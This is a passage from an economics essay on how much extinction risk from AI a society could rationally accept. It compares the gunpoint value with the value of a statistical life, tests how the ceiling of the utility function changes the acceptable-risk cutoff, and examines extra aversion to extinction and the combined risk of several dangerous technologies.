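Another check is to ask what people would pay to avoid certain death. Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2022), in *Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic and at Gunpoint*, call this the gunpoint value, after a robber who demands money or your life. They modelled people who choose how much to consume, invest and spend on their health, and fitted the model to an American household survey. In their online appendix, they estimate the VSL at $4.98 million and the gunpoint value at $251,000, about a twentieth as much. In a 2018 working paper, the same economists estimated $8.35 million and $447,000, a similar ratio.

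The gap arises because people can't pay more than they have. Someone at gunpoint would hand over all their wealth, including the value of their future earnings, and keep only what they need to subsist. Their attitude to risk makes no difference, because death is certain unless they pay. Hugonnier and colleagues find that the VSL equals the gunpoint value divided by the share of extra wealth that people consume each year. They estimate that share at 5.36%, which makes the VSL almost 19 times the gunpoint value.

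Martin and Pindyck expect the reverse, that people would pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain death. That can't be right for payments from a person's own money, because they put the typical VSL at about seven times lifetime consumption, which hardly anyone could pay. They are right about compensation, which rises without limit in the last column of the table above.

As the risk grows, two opposing effects change how much a person will pay to reduce it. A person who will probably die anyway has little use for money and will spend it freely on a chance of survival. But each payment also leaves them poorer, which makes the next one more painful. Hugonnier and colleagues trace this distinction to the economists Pratt and Zeckhauser, who thought the second effect would be stronger for large risks. The gunpoint estimates are consistent with this.

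The gunpoint value is limited by what people can afford, so it doesn't measure how much they value being alive. In Jones's model, even someone with v = 6 gives up no more than 86% of their consumption to escape certain death, a seventh of what the VSL would suggest. Treating the gunpoint value as the value of being alive would justify an enormous gamble. Spreading $251,000 over 40 years and dividing by $56,000 of annual consumption gives v = 0.11, which would put the cutoff for the simplest gamble at 90%. An AI developer is asking people to accept a new risk in return for wealth, so the relevant amount is the compensation they would need, not what they would pay to escape certain death.

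The gunpoint value therefore gives no reason to raise the cutoff, but it is relevant to how much a society could spend to prevent extinction. Martin and Pindyck point out that a country's VSLs can easily add up to more than its projected GDP over the next 40 years. At $10 million per American and annual GDP of $85,000 per person, the VSLs total almost three times 40 years of GDP at that level, which people could not collectively pay however much they value their lives.

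### The same choices today, different ceilings

Even perfect knowledge of v and γ at today's incomes would not determine the cutoff. Suppose that γ is 2 for everyone who consumes up to twice the American average, and that a different curvature, k, applies above that level. At twice the average, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/4. Beyond it, the worth of an extra unit is 1/4 × (2/c)^k. All the gains above twice the average then add up to 0.5/(k−1), so the ceiling is

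6.5 + 0.5/(k − 1)

All the functions in the next table use this rule. They make the same predictions about the wages, insurance and safety purchases of anyone whose consumption stays below twice the average.

| Curvature above twice the average, k | Ceiling | Cutoff, today's consumption or unlimited | Cutoff, 2% growth or 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.75 | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| 2 (Jones's function) | 7.0 | 14.3% | 4.9% |
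| 1.5 | 7.5 | 20.0% | 7.8% |
| 1.1 | 11.5 | 47.8% | 16.7% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | none | any risk below 100% | 23.4% |

With 10% growth, the highest cutoff is about seven times the lowest. Raising v from 2 to 12 changes the γ = 2 cutoff by a factor of 4.5. So an assumption about how much people would enjoy wealth most of them have never had can affect the cutoff more than the whole range of plausible values of life.

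Data on rich people could narrow this down in principle. If the average American's VSL is $10 million, Jones's function implies about $180 million for someone who consumes four times the average, while the logarithmic version implies about $91 million. Most American studies find a much weaker link between income and the VSL than either function implies, so they can't be used to choose between the two. Constant curvature is usually defended on the grounds that it is simple and no other shape has better support. That justifies using it as a baseline, but it could be wrong in either direction. Benefits that money can't buy, such as restored youth, would raise the ceiling further.

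Economists had a similar argument in the 1970s. Linnerooth (1975), in *A Critique of Recent Modelling Efforts*, reviewed three models, including Jones-Lee's, that derived the value of life from the utility of consumption. Dan Usher had applied one of them to Canadian data and got an average value of $91,000 for 1961. By varying the discount rate and the curvature of the utility function, he could get anything from $33,000 to $1.33 million.

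Linnerooth objected that such models count only the material side of life. If wellbeing is proportional to consumption, a person should be indifferent between two gambles. The first gives equal chances of consuming one unit or three, and the second gives equal chances of consuming four units or dying. Both average two units, but hardly anyone would be indifferent.

Jones's function passes this test. If one unit equals today's consumption, expected wellbeing is 6.33 for the first gamble and 3.38 for the second. The function passes because Jones sets its intercept, ū, from evidence about risks to life instead of deriving it from consumption. But he still derives the distance between present wellbeing and the ceiling from consumption alone, so half of Linnerooth's criticism also applies to his function.

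### Asking people what risk they would accept

Asking people directly what chance of extinction they would accept for a given rise in living standards is one way to avoid relying on the utility function. The surveys of AI researchers discussed earlier didn't include this question, so they don't show the highest risk those researchers would accept.

A useful survey would have to vary both the risk and the reward. If people would accept at most a 2% risk for either doubled consumption or a hundredfold rise, their wellbeing probably has a low ceiling. In Jones's simplest gamble with γ = 2, the highest acceptable risk is 7.7% for a doubling and 14.2% for a hundredfold rise. The ratio between respondents' maximum risks for the two rewards would help measure curvature at incomes that no wage study covers.

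The answers would need careful interpretation, given how the British respondents handled much simpler questions about car safety. Many people might also answer "zero". Some would be unwilling to trade any risk of extinction for wealth, while others might doubt they would receive the wealth or think nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives. Only the first group would be giving a cutoff in Jones's sense. Such a survey could still show what the public would consent to, which a government may care about more than what maximizes expected wellbeing.

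### When everyone dies together

Like Jones, Martin and Pindyck assume that a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population. In their model, pandemics and other catastrophes kill people at random and leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. The loss is proportional to the share of people who die, so a catastrophe that kills everyone is ten times as bad as one that kills a tenth of the population.

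Their model also expresses deaths as an equivalent loss of income. With a VSL of seven times lifetime consumption and γ = 2, killing a fraction φ of the population is as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by 1 − 1/(1 + 7φ). The equivalent cut is 26% if 5% of people die, roughly the toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic, and 41% if 10% die. If everyone dies, the formula gives 87.5%, so human extinction would be no worse than everyone living permanently on an eighth of their present consumption. For an average American that is about $7,000 a year, roughly six times the living standard of the least developed countries.

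Almost nobody would be indifferent between those two outcomes. One explanation is that the utility function exaggerates how bad it is to be poor. Such an exaggeration wouldn't affect the extinction cutoff, which depends only on wellbeing at today's consumption and above. The other explanation is that extinction destroys something that separate deaths do not, and that would lower the cutoff.

*The Economics of p(doom)* offers an evolutionary reason why people might feel this way. A family line can recover from individual deaths if the survivors have more children, but not if everyone dies at once. The paper cites the economists Robson and Samuelson, who found that evolution should favour more caution about shared risks than about equally large separate ones. If a tenth of a population dies every year, births can replace them indefinitely. If everyone instead faces a 10% chance each year of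 dying together, the population's chance of surviving 50 years is about 0.5%. This explains the instinct but doesn't show that a planner should follow it.

To put the instinct into the calculation, let X be the extra loss from extinction, beyond the wellbeing of the people who would otherwise be alive. It could stand for distant generations that Jones's discounting almost ignores, or for the end of everything people hoped would outlast them. It uses the same units as average yearly wellbeing. Extinction then has the value −X instead of zero, and the cutoff becomes

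δ* = (U_AI − U0) / (U_AI + X)

where U0 and U_AI are average wellbeing without AI and with it. For γ = 2 and v = 6:

| Extra loss, X | Cutoff, today's consumption or unlimited | Cutoff, 2% growth or 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| None (Jones) | 14.3% | 4.9% |
| 6, as much as the value of life today | 7.7% | 2.6% |
| 60, ten times as much | 1.5% | 0.5% |

We can't infer X from the value of a statistical life (VSL), because a worker who accepts a dangerous job risks their own life but expects their children, their country and humanity to carry on. Somebody could therefore accept the standard VSL and still set their cutoff for acceptable extinction risk at 0.5%.

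Treating X as fixed assumes that the extra loss doesn't depend on how rich the survivors are. If people care about others in proportion to their wellbeing, AI also increases the value of what they could lose, so the gain and the loss grow together and the cutoff stays where it was. But if utility is bounded, a fixed X is a reasonable approximation for distant generations, because ordinary growth will bring them close to the ceiling even without AI.

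The strongest defence of Jones's symmetry is that giving it up can lead a planner to choose more expected deaths. With X = 6, a 10% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 0.1 × (6 + 6), or 1.2 units. The certain death of 19% of people, chosen at random, is a loss of 0.19 × 6, or 1.14 units. The planner would therefore choose the certain deaths, which nearly doubles each person's risk of dying. If people cared only about their own survival, they would all object, but people who also care about what they leave behind might agree with the planner. The dispute is then about how many people hold such values and how strongly.

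*The Economics of p(doom)* instead suggests that any systematic extra weight on extinction adds to the discount rate. For a one-time gamble, however, a higher discount rate can raise the acceptable risk. In Jones's formula with unlimited consumption, raising r from 2% to 3% increases the cutoff for γ = 2 from 7.1% to 8.6%. In the paper's own results for γ = 1.5 and growth of 30%, raising the discount rate from 1% to 3% increases the acceptable risk from 0.22% to 0.28%. Aversion to extinction should make a planner more cautious, so it belongs in X.

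The same paper warns that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies may decide for everyone how much risk to take, and that their careers suggest unusually little fear of existential risk. Competition may push them to take even more. Humanity could then take more risk than the average person wants. That would raise the risk people face without changing how much they should accept.

Extra concern about extinction doesn't always count against AI. Suppose that without AI, humanity faces a 5% chance of extinction from another cause, such as an engineered pandemic, and that a successful AI would remove this risk. With X = 60, the cutoff for the simplest gamble then rises from 1.5% to 6.4%. As X grows, the cutoff approaches 5% instead of zero, because the planner ends up comparing the risk of extinction from AI with the risk of extinction without it. A planner who cares intensely about humanity's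 survival therefore needs to know both risks.

### Several dangers at once

Martin and Pindyck also object to judging large threats one at a time. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works when each project is small compared with the economy, but a major catastrophe changes the value of preventing others. They find that people should give up more than 10% of consumption to avoid future pandemics, a good part of which is due to the separate threat of deep recessions, and that avoiding both is worth less than the sum of avoiding each alone.

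For AI, the cutoff applies to the total risk. Suppose four new technologies each carry a 4% chance of extinction, and each looks acceptable on its own. Together they carry a risk of 1 − 0.96^4, or 15.1%. With γ = 2 and v = 6, that is more than is acceptable in the simplest gamble, even in exchange for unlimited consumption.

Each success would also make people richer and so lower the cutoff for the next gamble. A regulator who allowed each new AI system risk up to the full cutoff would therefore approve too much risk. If a system replaces a more dangerous one, however, the regulator should count only the difference in risk between them.
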